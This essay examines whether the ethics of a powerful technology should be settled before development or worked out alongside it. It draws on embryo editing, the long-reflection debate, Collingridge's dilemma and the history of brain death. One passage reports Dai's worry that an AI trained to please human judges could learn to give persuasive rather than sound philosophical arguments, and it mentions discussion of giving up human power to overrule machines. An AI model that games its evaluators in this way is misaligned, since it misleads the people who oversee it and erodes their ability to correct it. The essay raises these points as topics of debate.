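# Should ethics come before technology or alongside it? The argument that those who wait are displaced by the less scrupulous

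## The argument and its five premises

Some people who study the ethics of technology hold that a society should settle the main moral questions about a powerful technology before anyone develops it further. Others answer that whoever waits leaves the technology to people who do not, and that ethical and technical work should therefore advance together. The dispute has come up over nuclear weapons, genetics, artificial intelligence and ordinary commercial software.

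A laboratory that can edit human embryos must decide whether to stop until the moral questions have answers. Heritable editing changes DNA that the resulting children will pass on to their own children. The staff may believe they could soon correct a gene that causes a serious disease. They also know that people disagree about whether the aim is worthwhile. *Ethics parallel research* (Jongsma and Bredenoord, 2020) points out that would-be parents could instead use donated eggs or sperm, or have embryos tested before implantation. Meanwhile, another laboratory with fewer doubts is a year behind. Real laboratories are close to this position. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reported that two companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, planned to explore editing in human embryos while questions of safety, ethics and oversight remained open. Even if neither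 company is careless, a more hesitant laboratory may worry about what its own hesitation will achieve.

The same worry appears in a much more modest study. *The Moral-IT Deck* (Urquhart and Craigon, 2020) tested a pack of cards with questions about ethics, law, privacy and security on 20 people who develop technology. Most were academics, but one group was made up of four commercial developers from finance, software and human resources, who started from the law and treated ethics as secondary. They feared that a company that paid for ethical practice would lose out to a competitor that saved the money. "There will always be somebody who is willing to do it", the group said, and that somebody "might not be as scrupulous as we are".

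The four people in the workshop supply useful terms for the argument, though their views are not evidence about how markets behave. A scrupulous actor is a person, company or state that accepts real disadvantages to avoid doing wrong with a technology. The developers complained of a competitor with fewer scruples, though not necessarily none. They feared displacement, in which a scrupulous actor holds back and a less scrupulous one takes the place it would have had.

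The displacement argument makes a stronger claim than the familiar excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) call that excuse the "replacement logic" and give examples, including firms that sell weapons to dictators and doctors who overprescribe opioids. If the dictator gets the same weapons from another seller, refusing to sell achieves nothing but does no harm. The displacement argument adds that refusing makes matters worse. Farmers who keep animals in cages make this claim when they warn that, without cages, their country would import cheaper and less humane meat. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, any decision not to build invites a reply that makes both claims: "someone else will, and they may likely do it worse".

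### Three orders of work

Ethics first, or the sequential approach, is the view that people should settle the main moral questions about a technology before they develop it further. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) takes this position on heritable editing. It opposes use for at least ten years and calls for a moratorium until ethical, legal and governance frameworks exist and "society reaches a consensus on its use". Its case rests on moral disagreement, unproven safety and a lack of medical need. Ethics-first proposals can differ in which stage of the work they would delay. Smith and Hunt want to stop use, while a stricter advocate would also halt laboratory research.

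The technology-first approach is to build first and consider the ethics afterwards. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, described it to a US security hearing in 1954, in testimony that the quotation site WIST (2025) reproduces. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and that the argument about what to do with it came after the technical success. Sometimes the developers never have that argument. Green, in *Ethics Is More Important than Technology* (2020), recalls asking AI researchers whether they would freely release a program that could read as well as a clever high-school student. When Green raised the danger that a totalitarian state would use it for surveillance, the researchers replied that this was beyond their control.

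In the parallel approach, ethical and technical work proceed at the same time and each can change the other. In a 2024 paper that Harvard Medical School reported on, the ethicist Jeantine Lunshof and the philosopher Julia Rijssenbeek argued that ethics belongs inside the research itself, not "after scientific breakthroughs". Jongsma and Bredenoord use "parallel" in much the same way, for guidance that ethicists give from inside the field while the technology develops. They contrast it with ethical work done without contact with the field, or with contact only once the technology exists.

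The two careful approaches disagree about whether engineers must wait while the ethical analysis is done, but they can agree on when that analysis should begin. Jongsma and Bredenoord divide ethical analysis into work done before a technology takes shape, during its design and after it exists, and they want parallel research to cover the first two phases. An advocate of the parallel approach may therefore start on the ethics as early as an advocate of ethics first.

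Slogans are a poor guide to who holds which view. Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, takes the parallel view in *In an Era of Digital Disruptions, Ethics Can't Be an Afterthought*, which describes ethics and technology as contributing to each other, although its call for ethics "right from the start" sounds sequential. Green's title ranks ethics above technology in authority. That ranking doesn't settle which should come first in time, so defenders of either order could accept it.

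### What it would mean to solve a moral problem

"Solve the ethics first" can be a modest or an enormous request, because "solve" has at least three senses in these debates.

In the most demanding sense, solving a moral problem means finding the true answer and a theory that explains why it is true. For embryo editing, this would include knowing what moral status an embryo has and what parents owe to children who do not yet exist. Some people who want to halt work on very powerful AI use "solve" this way. They think nobody should give such a system goals before we know which goals are right. A few would leave that question to a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

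A second sense is broad agreement. In 2015, the organisers of the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing committed to "broad societal consensus". Such agreement is different from truth, since a whole society may agree on something false and a true theory may persuade almost nobody.

The third sense is a rule good enough to act on. Such a rule sets out what a clinic may do, who checks the work and when to stop, and people can follow it while still disagreeing about the underlying theory. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published an essay objecting to a shift from the second sense towards the third. The presidents of three national science academies had written in the journal *Science* that the world needed "criteria and standards" for editing embryos for reproduction, after which the practice would be permissible. They also asked for scientific consensus, whereas the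 2015 statement had asked for societal consensus. According to the essay, this handed a decision that belonged to everyone to scientists who already agreed with one another. The senses therefore differ partly in who decides that the problem is solved.

Advocates of putting ethics first ask for different things. Smith and Hunt want both a framework of rules and a consensus. Jasanoff (2020), in *Ethics First*, thinks the usual question, whether a technology is safe to use, is too narrow, and wants people to ask which conceptions of human flourishing should guide powerful tools. A safety rule could be in place for years before anyone answered that broader question.

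### The argument, step by step

The reply to ethics first has five premises.

1. Nobody will have solved the relevant moral problems by the time someone can build the technology (the time premise).
2. Ethical work goes better alongside technical work than before it, and improves the technical work in turn (the learning premise).
3. If scrupulous actors wait, less scrupulous ones will build the technology anyway, and soon (the rival premise).
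4. Those who build a technology shape its design, norms and uses far more than those who stand aside (the influence premise).
5. A scrupulous actor that takes part stays scrupulous and makes the outcome better on balance, even counting any speeding up that it causes (the improvement premise).

Therefore scrupulous actors should help build the technology and work on its ethics at the same time, using each to correct the other, rather than wait until the moral problems are solved.

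For the embryo laboratory, the time premise means that staff cannot count on having an answer before the editing works. How strong this premise is depends on whether "solve" means finding a true moral theory or only a workable rule. The rival premise means that the technology will continue even if the laboratory stops, and the influence premise means that the laboratory would then have little say in how others use it. Even if all three premises hold, the laboratory might do no good by carrying on, because it might lose its scruples under pressure or speed up its competitor's work. The improvement premise is meant to rule out both possibilities.

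The five premises combine two independent claims. One, that parallel work is better in itself, rests on the learning premise alone. Suppose one laboratory had the only means of editing embryos and no prospect of a competitor. If the learning premise is true, that laboratory should still do the ethical and scientific work together, because its ethicists would understand the problems better by seeing the technique and its scientists would design better by working with the ethicists. It could go as slowly as it liked and stop whenever the ethical work fell behind.

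The other claim is that waiting defeats its own purpose. People wait so that the technology will arrive in a morally better form, but if the rival and influence premises are true, it arrives in a worse one while they think. This could hold even if the learning premise were false. Suppose philosophers did their best work on embryo editing years in advance, far from any laboratory. Ethics first would then be the better method, but a scrupulous laboratory with a reckless competitor might still have to do its ethics alongside the science as a second best.

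Refuting one claim therefore does not refute the other. The claims also differ on speed, because the learning premise gives no reason to hurry, while a rival who is a year behind does. An actor that accepts both has to decide how much careful work it can do before the competitor catches up. The four software developers thought they were in roughly this position. Several AI companies have made the same argument for building systems whose dangers they warn about.

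Besides its five premises, the argument assumes that the person who reasons this way cares about the ultimate consequences of the choice. Dewatripont and Tirole list this assumption separately in their analysis of the replacement logic. Somebody who thinks that editing an embryo is simply wrong, whatever others do, could accept all five premises and still refuse to take part.

### Three views that resemble it

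This argument is most often confused with the slogan "build it first, because someone will", which keeps the rival premise and drops the rest. The slogan requires no ethical work before, during or after development, and an unscrupulous company can use it as easily as a careful one. One can tell the two apart by asking what the speaker would do differently from the rival. A laboratory that would edit the same embryos in the same way and under the same safeguards as its competitor cannot rely on the improvement premise, because its participation would improve nothing.

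The ethics-first position is easy to mistake for the precautionary principle, the idea behind "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Most versions share three elements: uncertainty, harm and precautionary action.

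The precautionary principle addresses uncertainty about whether an activity will do damage, whereas ethics first addresses moral uncertainty, which can remain after the facts are settled. If embryo editing proved perfectly safe, the precautionary principle would provide much less reason to object, but Jasanoff's question about human flourishing would be as open as before. In practice the two approaches can recommend the same pause, especially under the Wingspread wording, but they can also conflict. Some philosophers read the precautionary principle as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst possible outcome is a reckless laboratory working alone, maximin could favor having the careful laboratory continue.

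A third related question is the order in which technologies arrive. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) propose that governments and funders delay or halt technologies that raise risks, and give preference to defensive technologies, safety technologies and safer substitutes. Their model is climate policy, where developing low-emission technologies early reduces the harm from others. An earlier working paper uses the better-known name, *Differential technology development*. The proposal concerns the timing of technologies relative to one another and doesn't settle whether ethics should come before technology or alongside it. An advocate of ethics first could use a moratorium to develop protective technologies, and someone who favours parallel development could also give them priority.

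The proposal is even in some tension with the argument above. It works only if someone can change when a dangerous technology arrives, which Sandbrink and colleagues think is sometimes possible. The more often this is possible, the less often it is true that a technology will arrive soon no matter who holds back.

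## Can the moral problems be solved first?

The time premise looks sound if solving a moral problem means finding the true answer. Philosophers have argued about the foundations of ethics for more than two thousand years and still disagree. Meanwhile, the philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that we should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. The premise is weaker if solving a moral problem only requires finding a workable rule.

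The most ambitious advocates of waiting would delay the technology for as long as the ethical thinking takes, even if that is thousands of years, because they do not expect ethics to speed up.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord described such a delay in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could end humanity or ruin its future. People would first reach "existential security", in which those risks are low and stay low. The long reflection would come next, and people would wait until it was over to take the steps that settle the matter for good. MacAskill, who has promoted the idea with Ord, describes the long reflection in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a flourishing society would be.

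Ordinary life and invention would carry on. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, Ord explained that the delay would apply only to radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) and the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People could still develop narrower tools such as theorem provers. *The Precipice* also treats the genetic improvement of human biology as something people could rush into. The delay might therefore eventually cover the embryo laboratory, though probably not the correction of one disease gene in a few families.

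Ord would ideally allow thousands of years to solve the moral problems. He calculates that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future, so waiting a few thousand would lose little of it.

The argument for such a long wait starts from past mistakes. In *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, asks what earlier societies would have done if they had settled space without examining their values. A few centuries ago they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago they might have taken segregation. Settlers today might take factory farming. The earlier societies also believed they had avoided serious moral error, which is a reason to distrust the same belief now.

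The choice between two respectable moral theories can also determine whether a very large project counts as good or bad. Totalism is the view that the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare. Critical-level views instead sum the amounts by which each member's welfare exceeds a threshold, subtracting any shortfall. If someone created a thousand digital minds, each with a welfare of 1, and the threshold were 3, the project would score +1,000 under totalism and −2,000 under a critical-level view. Anyone who filled several galaxies with such minds before knowing which theory was right might do great good or great harm, and would have no way to undo it.

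### Dai's case that humans are not ready

Dai thinks more time to reflect would not be enough. On this view, humans cannot safely build or oversee very powerful AI, or serve as the model for its values, because their thinking is too flawed. Dai proposes a "long self-correction" to fix these flaws first, and accepts that it may fail.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* lists eight human flaws. People have no workable moral framework, since theories based on consequences, duties and virtues all have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't realise how bad they are. Dai's examples of this overconfidence include the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of MIRI, an AI safety institute. In practice, morality is a kind of status game in which careful philosophy usually puts a player at a disadvantage. Power and rank, which not everybody can have,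 motivate people strongly, yet those who plan for the long-term future seldom discuss this. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily lead people astray. Nobody understands the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to improve at it. People also underestimate the extent of these problems, so they put too much faith in partial remedies.

One partial remedy Dai mentions is the belief that "we just need the right people to win the AI race", which is close to the displacement argument. Dai objects that the right people have the same eight flaws as everyone else.

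Some readers disputed the diagnosis. One blamed FTX's collapse on fraud and bad incentives, and another noted that its founder could have avoided the disaster by following the rules. These replies address only part of the list. The rule against taking customers' money is well known, but no comparable rule covers creating digital minds or redesigning the human species.

Dai has hope for the self-correction because humans have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time. Dai would preserve the conditions in which they did so and give nobody the power to end that progress permanently. Ord regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but doubts that "humans are bad at philosophy" is a meaningful statement. They disagree more clearly about the order of work. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first and think afterwards. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until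 the correction is largely complete, because flawed people might lock in a mistake early or stop reflecting too soon.

Dai therefore fully accepts the time premise but draws the opposite conclusion from it. If the moral problems will remain unsolved, that is a reason to stop when there is no rival, and a reason to go ahead only if somebody else would otherwise build the technology.

### Putting numbers on the wait

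Suppose an irreversible step is worth +100 if a certain moral view is right and −100 if it is wrong, and the view has a 60% chance of being right. Taking the step now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, compared with 0 for never taking it.

Now suppose that a study costing 10 would reveal whether the view is right. In the 60% of cases where it is, people take the step and gain 100. In the other 40%, they refrain and lose nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, which is 30 more than acting at once. The study's only benefit is avoiding a 40% chance of losing 100, so it would be worth doing at any cost below 40.

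This assumes that the study produces an answer. If it might not, and people would then take the step anyway, waiting is better than acting now only when the chance of an answer is above 25%.

A study may also give the wrong answer. Suppose it always reaches a verdict, and the verdict is correct 70% of the time, whichever view is true. People who follow it can expect 20, the same as without it. If the verdict is correct only 60% of the time, they can expect 10. People who overrate their own philosophy could therefore wait for the study and end up worse off than if they had acted at once. Dai's doubts about human judgement are a reason to distrust the results of a hurried inquiry, as well as a reason not to act without one.

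The value of waiting also depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. If people would soon recognise a mistake and could undo it, losing 20 in all instead of 100, acting at once would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, slightly more than the study is worth. An advocate of the long reflection can therefore let most innovation continue while objecting to the few irreversible steps.

The calculation also assumes that humanity will survive to use the answer and that nobody else will take the step during the study, which contradicts the rival premise. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that everyone might die while reflecting. Ord's order of work puts safety first, which would keep that risk small. But if Dai is right about the order, people would have to reflect while the risk was still high.

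### Could anyone enforce the delay?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a very bad idea. Similar small choices by many people can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would need much more control over daily life than it would to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson would call such an authority a world government. People who grew up under it might see a static world as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

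Ord calls the charge that he and MacAskill would freeze the whole of society a straw man. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he pointed out that neither of them had proposed to ban all new technology until the reflection was complete. That answers the charge, but enforcement remains a large problem. Somebody would have to stop every laboratory in the world from building superintelligence, for thousands of years on Ord's preferred timetable. Ord is also wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, because that could increase the chance of getting stuck, but it is hard to see how a ban could last that long without one.

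The reply also leaves Hanson's point about small choices unanswered, because a ban on a few radical technologies would not stop a gradual change in customs or institutions that closed off options just as firmly. An advocate could answer that even endless reflection would be better than extinction, and many people would agree. But humanity would then never act on what it had learned, which would defeat the purpose of reflecting.

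### Would people think better if they stopped?

Another critic accepts that moral progress matters but fears that a long halt would slow it. Trade and engineering punish mistakes. A firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt, and a badly designed bridge falls down. People who work under that discipline learn to follow an argument and take objections seriously, habits they can also use in ethics. Without that discipline, the critic argues, ideas will spread because they are enjoyable to believe or because they help one group shame another. An end to economic growth would make this worse, because people could then gain only at one another's expense and would use moral argument to claim a larger share.

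The critic's historical example is Japan, which, as far as the critic knew, did not use its centuries of near-isolation to produce any great advance. One country is weak evidence, and the objection applies mainly to a version of the plan that stops growth, which the plan's best-known advocates do not ask for. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, lists material abundance and scientific knowledge among the things that would help a society whatever future it aimed for. Ord wants scientists to keep working during the reflection so that people understand the limits of what they can achieve.

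History gives some support to both sides. Ord's optimism rests largely on the moral progress of the last three thousand years, and economies grew very slowly for most of that time, so moral thought evidently does not need rapid growth. But the people who made that progress lived in working societies, where wars, harvests and courts tested their ideas. The objection is therefore strongest against moral reflection conducted apart from practical life. The learning premise addresses how much people can learn about ethics from a working technology in particular.

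### When would the reflection be finished?

Moral inquiry has no agreed end point. One reader asked Dai how anyone would know when humans had become safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and concluded that the proposal could not get started. Other exchanges under *The Long (Self-)Correction* explain that the question is so hard because nobody can check a moral theory the way anyone can check a claimed prime factorization of a large number, by testing whether the factors are prime and multiply to the right total.

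The result may also depend on the order in which a person learns things. Someone who reads world history before Western philosophy might end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order. Moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's attitudes, can say that at least one of the two is wrong, though they may not know which. On some anti-realist views, the right answer for a person is whatever they conclude through a process they endorse. Two careful people could then reach different conclusions, with no further fact to determine which of them is right.

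Ord argues that people should eventually solve the moral problems if they remove the traps where they could get stuck and allow enough time. He is extrapolating from past progress, which isn't evidence of how much remains to be done. *For A Deep Reflection* gives a more modest defence of reflection that does not depend on moral realism. Someone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible should think carefully about how to do it, even if beauty is subjective. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount of reflection already, so anyone who denies that more would help ought to want less.

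This is a good argument for reflecting somewhat more than people do now. But it is no reason to think that the thousandth year of reflection would help as much as the first, and it does not show when to stop.

### Settling less at a time

People may not need to finish ethics first. Ord asks for sufficient confidence before each potentially irreversible action, so people could settle only the questions that the next such action raises. An embryo laboratory that works on cells in a dish needs a rule for obtaining and disposing of embryos. Before the first birth, it would also need to know what risks parents may accept for a child. Widespread use would raise further questions, including how a society that edits out a disability should treat people who have it. Answering these questions does not require a complete theory of value. Narrower questions are also easier to study and more likely to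 be answered, and both advantages strengthen the case for waiting in the calculation above.

The irreversible step is hard to recognise, and if Hanson is right about small choices, there may not be one. A hundred clinics could each make a decision that looks easy to reverse, and after thirty years parents might regard editing as a normal part of having a child.

MacAskill now proposes keeping options open by aiming for "viatopia", his word for a society that is on course for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where they should go. MacAskill contrasts this approach with aiming at a fixed ideal, which has gone badly in the past, and with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. The long reflection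 is one form viatopia could take. Forethought's conditions for it include a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public deliberation in which better arguments win over time.

Elsewhere Forethought lists practical ways to keep options open, including preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, slowing any very rapid growth in AI capabilities, and making explicitly temporary commitments. Temporary commitments partly address Hanson's fear of a regime that never ends. If a ban expires after twenty years unless governments renew it, a small group that wants to keep it has to win the argument again each time.

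The value of keeping options open depends on how well people eventually choose among them, so Dai's list is a problem for MacAskill. Better arguments will win in deliberation only if people can tell which arguments are better. If people mostly reward arguments that flatter them or raise their own status, a society could keep every option open for centuries and then choose badly.

### Leaving the questions to better thinkers

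Another possibility is to let somebody more capable do the philosophy later. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggests that a superintelligence could do ethics better than humans, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of the last chapter, he treats a discovery as making information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. For many questions in philosophy and mathematics, an earlier answer makes little difference, and later people or machines will probably be better equipped to find it. On this view, researchers should work now on problems where timing matters, such as AI safety.

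If Bostrom is right, the time premise is true of many moral problems but harmless for most of them. Nobody needs to know the correct theory of population ethics before building a machine, as long as the machine doesn't act on the wrong one in the meantime. One member of the reading group disagreed completely, and thought that the hardest questions in the book were about value itself and that an ideal planner would slow all of science until philosophy caught up.

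In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog defended a much shorter wait, arguing that AI-assisted thinkers might at some point make more philosophical progress in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand, so a "deep reflection" need not be long. A pause of a few years would also be far easier to enforce than the one Hanson criticises.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The same piece rates current models as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. One reason for optimism is that humans acquired some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, although evolution never selected them for it. A sufficiently intelligent machine might do the same, but it might also reach a perfectly consistent moral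 view from the wrong starting points.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to improve the odds. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and AIs that surpass the humans then grade the next generation. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. In the other plan, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the best performers about ethics.

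Both plans have weaknesses that their advocate admits. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, so the ladder would not lead to a single answer. Methods that succeed in forecasting may fail in ethics, where success could depend heavily on starting with the right intuitions. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, was sceptical that systems could evaluate one another as reliably as the ladder requires. The two also discussed whether humans could tell that an AI had become better than them at philosophy.

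Dai took up this last problem in a June 2026 interview with Forethought, discussing whether people must solve metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how to do it well, before they can trust an AI's answers to it. Human judges are the first rung of the ladder, and Dai thinks they are poor at philosophy and easy to manipulate. An AI trained to satisfy them might learn to produce convincing arguments faster than it learned to produce good ones. People would then have a confident verdict of unknown accuracy, which could be worse than no verdict under the earlier calculation.

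Keeping the power to overrule the machines would limit the damage, but it would also let people reject a correct answer because they disliked it. The Forethought interview covered the case for deliberately giving up that power.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to build the better thinker before it can help, and both Ord and Dai count superintelligence among the steps that ought to wait. A less powerful system might be able to advise on ethics without being dangerous itself. But Dai fears that AI will improve more slowly at philosophy and strategy than at programming, mathematics and science, where developers can check the results. In that case, the irreversible steps would become possible before the advice was any good.

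## What ethical and technical work learn from each other

Most plans for waiting assume that people can work out the ethics of a technology before they have it. According to the learning premise, the ethics and the engineering both go better when people work on them at the same time.

### Too early and too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a problem with putting either ethics or technology first. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know what those effects will be while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. In Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), the critic Evgeny Morozov quoted Collingridge's best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge added that by the time the need is obvious,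 change has become slow and expensive.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) works through Collingridge's example of the motor car in detail. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to the air or to social life. Today the effects are plain, but the car is very hard to change because many other technologies depend on it and would have to change too.

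An ethics committee that met in 1908 could have deliberated for ten years without learning that cars cause smog, because the evidence would come from millions of cars on the road. Waiting gains little when the missing knowledge can only come from widespread use. Building first supplies that knowledge, but only after refineries, suburbs and supermarkets have been built around the car.

The argument for doing ethical work alongside the engineering holds only if there is a period when people know enough about a technology and can still change it enough. Suppose that early on they can foresee 10% of its harms and prevent 90% of those, which avoids 9% of the harm. After mass adoption they recognise 90% of the harms but can prevent only 10% of those, which again avoids 9%. If both figures are 50% halfway through, stepping in then avoids 25%, and parallel work has a clear advantage. But if people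 halfway through can foresee only 15% of the harms and prevent half of those, they avoid 7.5%, so stepping in prevents little harm at any of the three stages.

An ethicist in Henry Ford's workshop would hardly have foreseen smog, and the same difficulty arises with most technologies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, effects typically become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and fit it into social and economic life, none of which an ethicist can observe in the laboratory.

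Since mistakes are bound to happen, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility, rather than relying on parallel ethics. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), this means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and avoiding high fixed costs when the cost of correction is unknown. Collingridge also thought that competition between firms or states makes correction harder, because it narrows the options and makes the people involved less critical. This is a problem for the displacement argument, since a laboratory that does its ethics alongside its science because a rival is close is working in the conditions where Collingridge expected correction to be difficult.

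Croy argues that the remedy fails by Collingridge's own standard. Flexibility costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have said how much to buy, because nobody knew what would need correcting. Croy responds that people are not that ignorant about most technologies. They could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. If that is right, the case for learning by building is strongest for technologies unlike any before them. For the rest, people can settle more of the ethics in advance from what they know about similar machines.

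### How the ventilator changed the definition of death

Collingridge's dilemma concerns facts about a technology's consequences. A technology can also disrupt the concepts people use to judge it, as the mechanical ventilator did with the concept of death.

Without machines, when the heart, lungs or brain fails, the others soon follow, so doctors once had no need to decide which failure made a person dead. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* recounts how artificial ventilation halved deaths among patients during a polio outbreak in Copenhagen in 1952. Doctors soon noticed that intensive care could also keep a body working long after the brain had stopped. In 1959 two French doctors, Mollaret and Goulon, named this condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

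*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) recounts that comatose patients on ventilators posed a practical problem before a philosophical one. They needed scarce care, and doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator. Transplant surgeons also wanted organs that had kept their blood supply. Both difficulties disappeared if the patients were already dead. In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed treating irreversible coma as death and gave tests for it: no brain-stem reflexes, no unaided breathing and a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity. The main reasons it gave were the burden on patients and families and the cost to the health system.

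American law did not yet recognise brain death in May 1968, when surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. They operated about twenty hours after he reached the hospital, without his family's consent, and the family sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was dead before the operation. No American court had accepted that definition of death before, though Kansas had passed the first statute recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of a university transplant programme.

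Philosophers and doctors argued in the 1970s about what the new category meant. The philosopher Robert Veatch held that a person dies when consciousness is gone for good, even if the body still breathes unaided. Paul Byrne, a specialist in newborn babies, and two co-authors held that a brain that has stopped working is not necessarily destroyed, so these patients are alive. Most people settled on a position between the two, defining death as the loss of function in the whole brain. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, a model statute for the American states, followed them. Under it, a person is dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Its drafters left open how the two tests are related because a philosophical commitment might have lost them support.

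It worked, in the sense that thirty-seven states have made it law. But an attempt to revise it began in 2020 and stopped without agreement in 2023. One difficulty was that doctors cannot reliably test every brain function. Peter Singer and Charles Camosy wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that if there had ever been a consensus that brain death is death, it no longer existed. Two years later, BioEdge's *Are ‘brain dead’ patients really dead?* reported on a paper by bioethicists Michael Nair-Collins and Frank Miller, who think such patients may keep the integrated functioning characteristic of a living human.

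The case supports the learning premise up to a point. The ventilator revealed that the ordinary idea of death combined several things that can occur separately. A philosopher in 1900 could have imagined a body that outlived its brain, but would have had little reason to work out what doctors owed to it. Yet the ethical work was hardly parallel, since the Harvard committee reported sixteen years after Copenhagen. The history is therefore good evidence that ethicists can learn from a technology, but it doesn't show that they learn faster or better by working alongside engineers. They also produced a rule good enough to act on without settling what death is, and that question remains unanswered.

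Privacy has changed in a similar way, with the law playing a larger part. On an older view, people have privacy as long as their information stays secret. Digital markets collect so much information that this standard has lost some of its appeal. Hopster and Maas (2023), in *The technology triad*, argue that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, helped a different idea take its place. Its makers wanted to preserve privacy, but the regulation mostly protects the "appropriate flow" of information. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor has given up secrecy, but would still have grounds to complain if the clinic sold the record to an advertiser. Hopster and Maas offer this account only as a plausible sketch, but it suggests that the people who write the rules, as well as those who build the technology, can influence how a concept changes.

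### Ethical demands on a design

Ethics can also shape technology, which sometimes changes ethics in turn. Hopster and Maas give the example of the contraceptive pill. Social activists drove its invention for moral and political reasons, but by separating sex from pregnancy, the pill then changed sexual morals in ways those activists had not expected.

A more recent example comes from machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from data. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how researchers showed early on that such programs would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities in predictable ways if organisations used them carelessly to make decisions about people. The researchers also proposed methods for reducing the bias and argued against deploying systems that nobody could repair. Lazar thinks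 this is why discriminatory algorithms have so far done less harm than that research might have led readers to fear.

The learning premise predicts this kind of exchange. The researchers could show the bias because they had programs to examine, and developers got methods for reducing it. But Lazar gives no figures for the harm avoided, and the modest total may have other explanations, such as organisations being slow to adopt the programs.

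Lazar also thinks that AI may be unusually open to influence from ethicists. Ethicists can advise on whether scientists should clone a human being, but they usually can't intervene in the cloning process. An AI developer, however, chooses many of the features that determine how a system behaves. If Lazar is right, the learning premise's claim that ethical work improves technical work is truer in some fields than in others. In an embryo laboratory, the most useful ethical advice may be about whether to continue.

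### How far ahead to look

In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, De Jong (2025) proposes that the kind of ethical work should depend on how mature the technology is. De Jong pairs NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness, which runs from basic research to a product on the market, with a scale of "ethics readiness", meaning how ready a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny.

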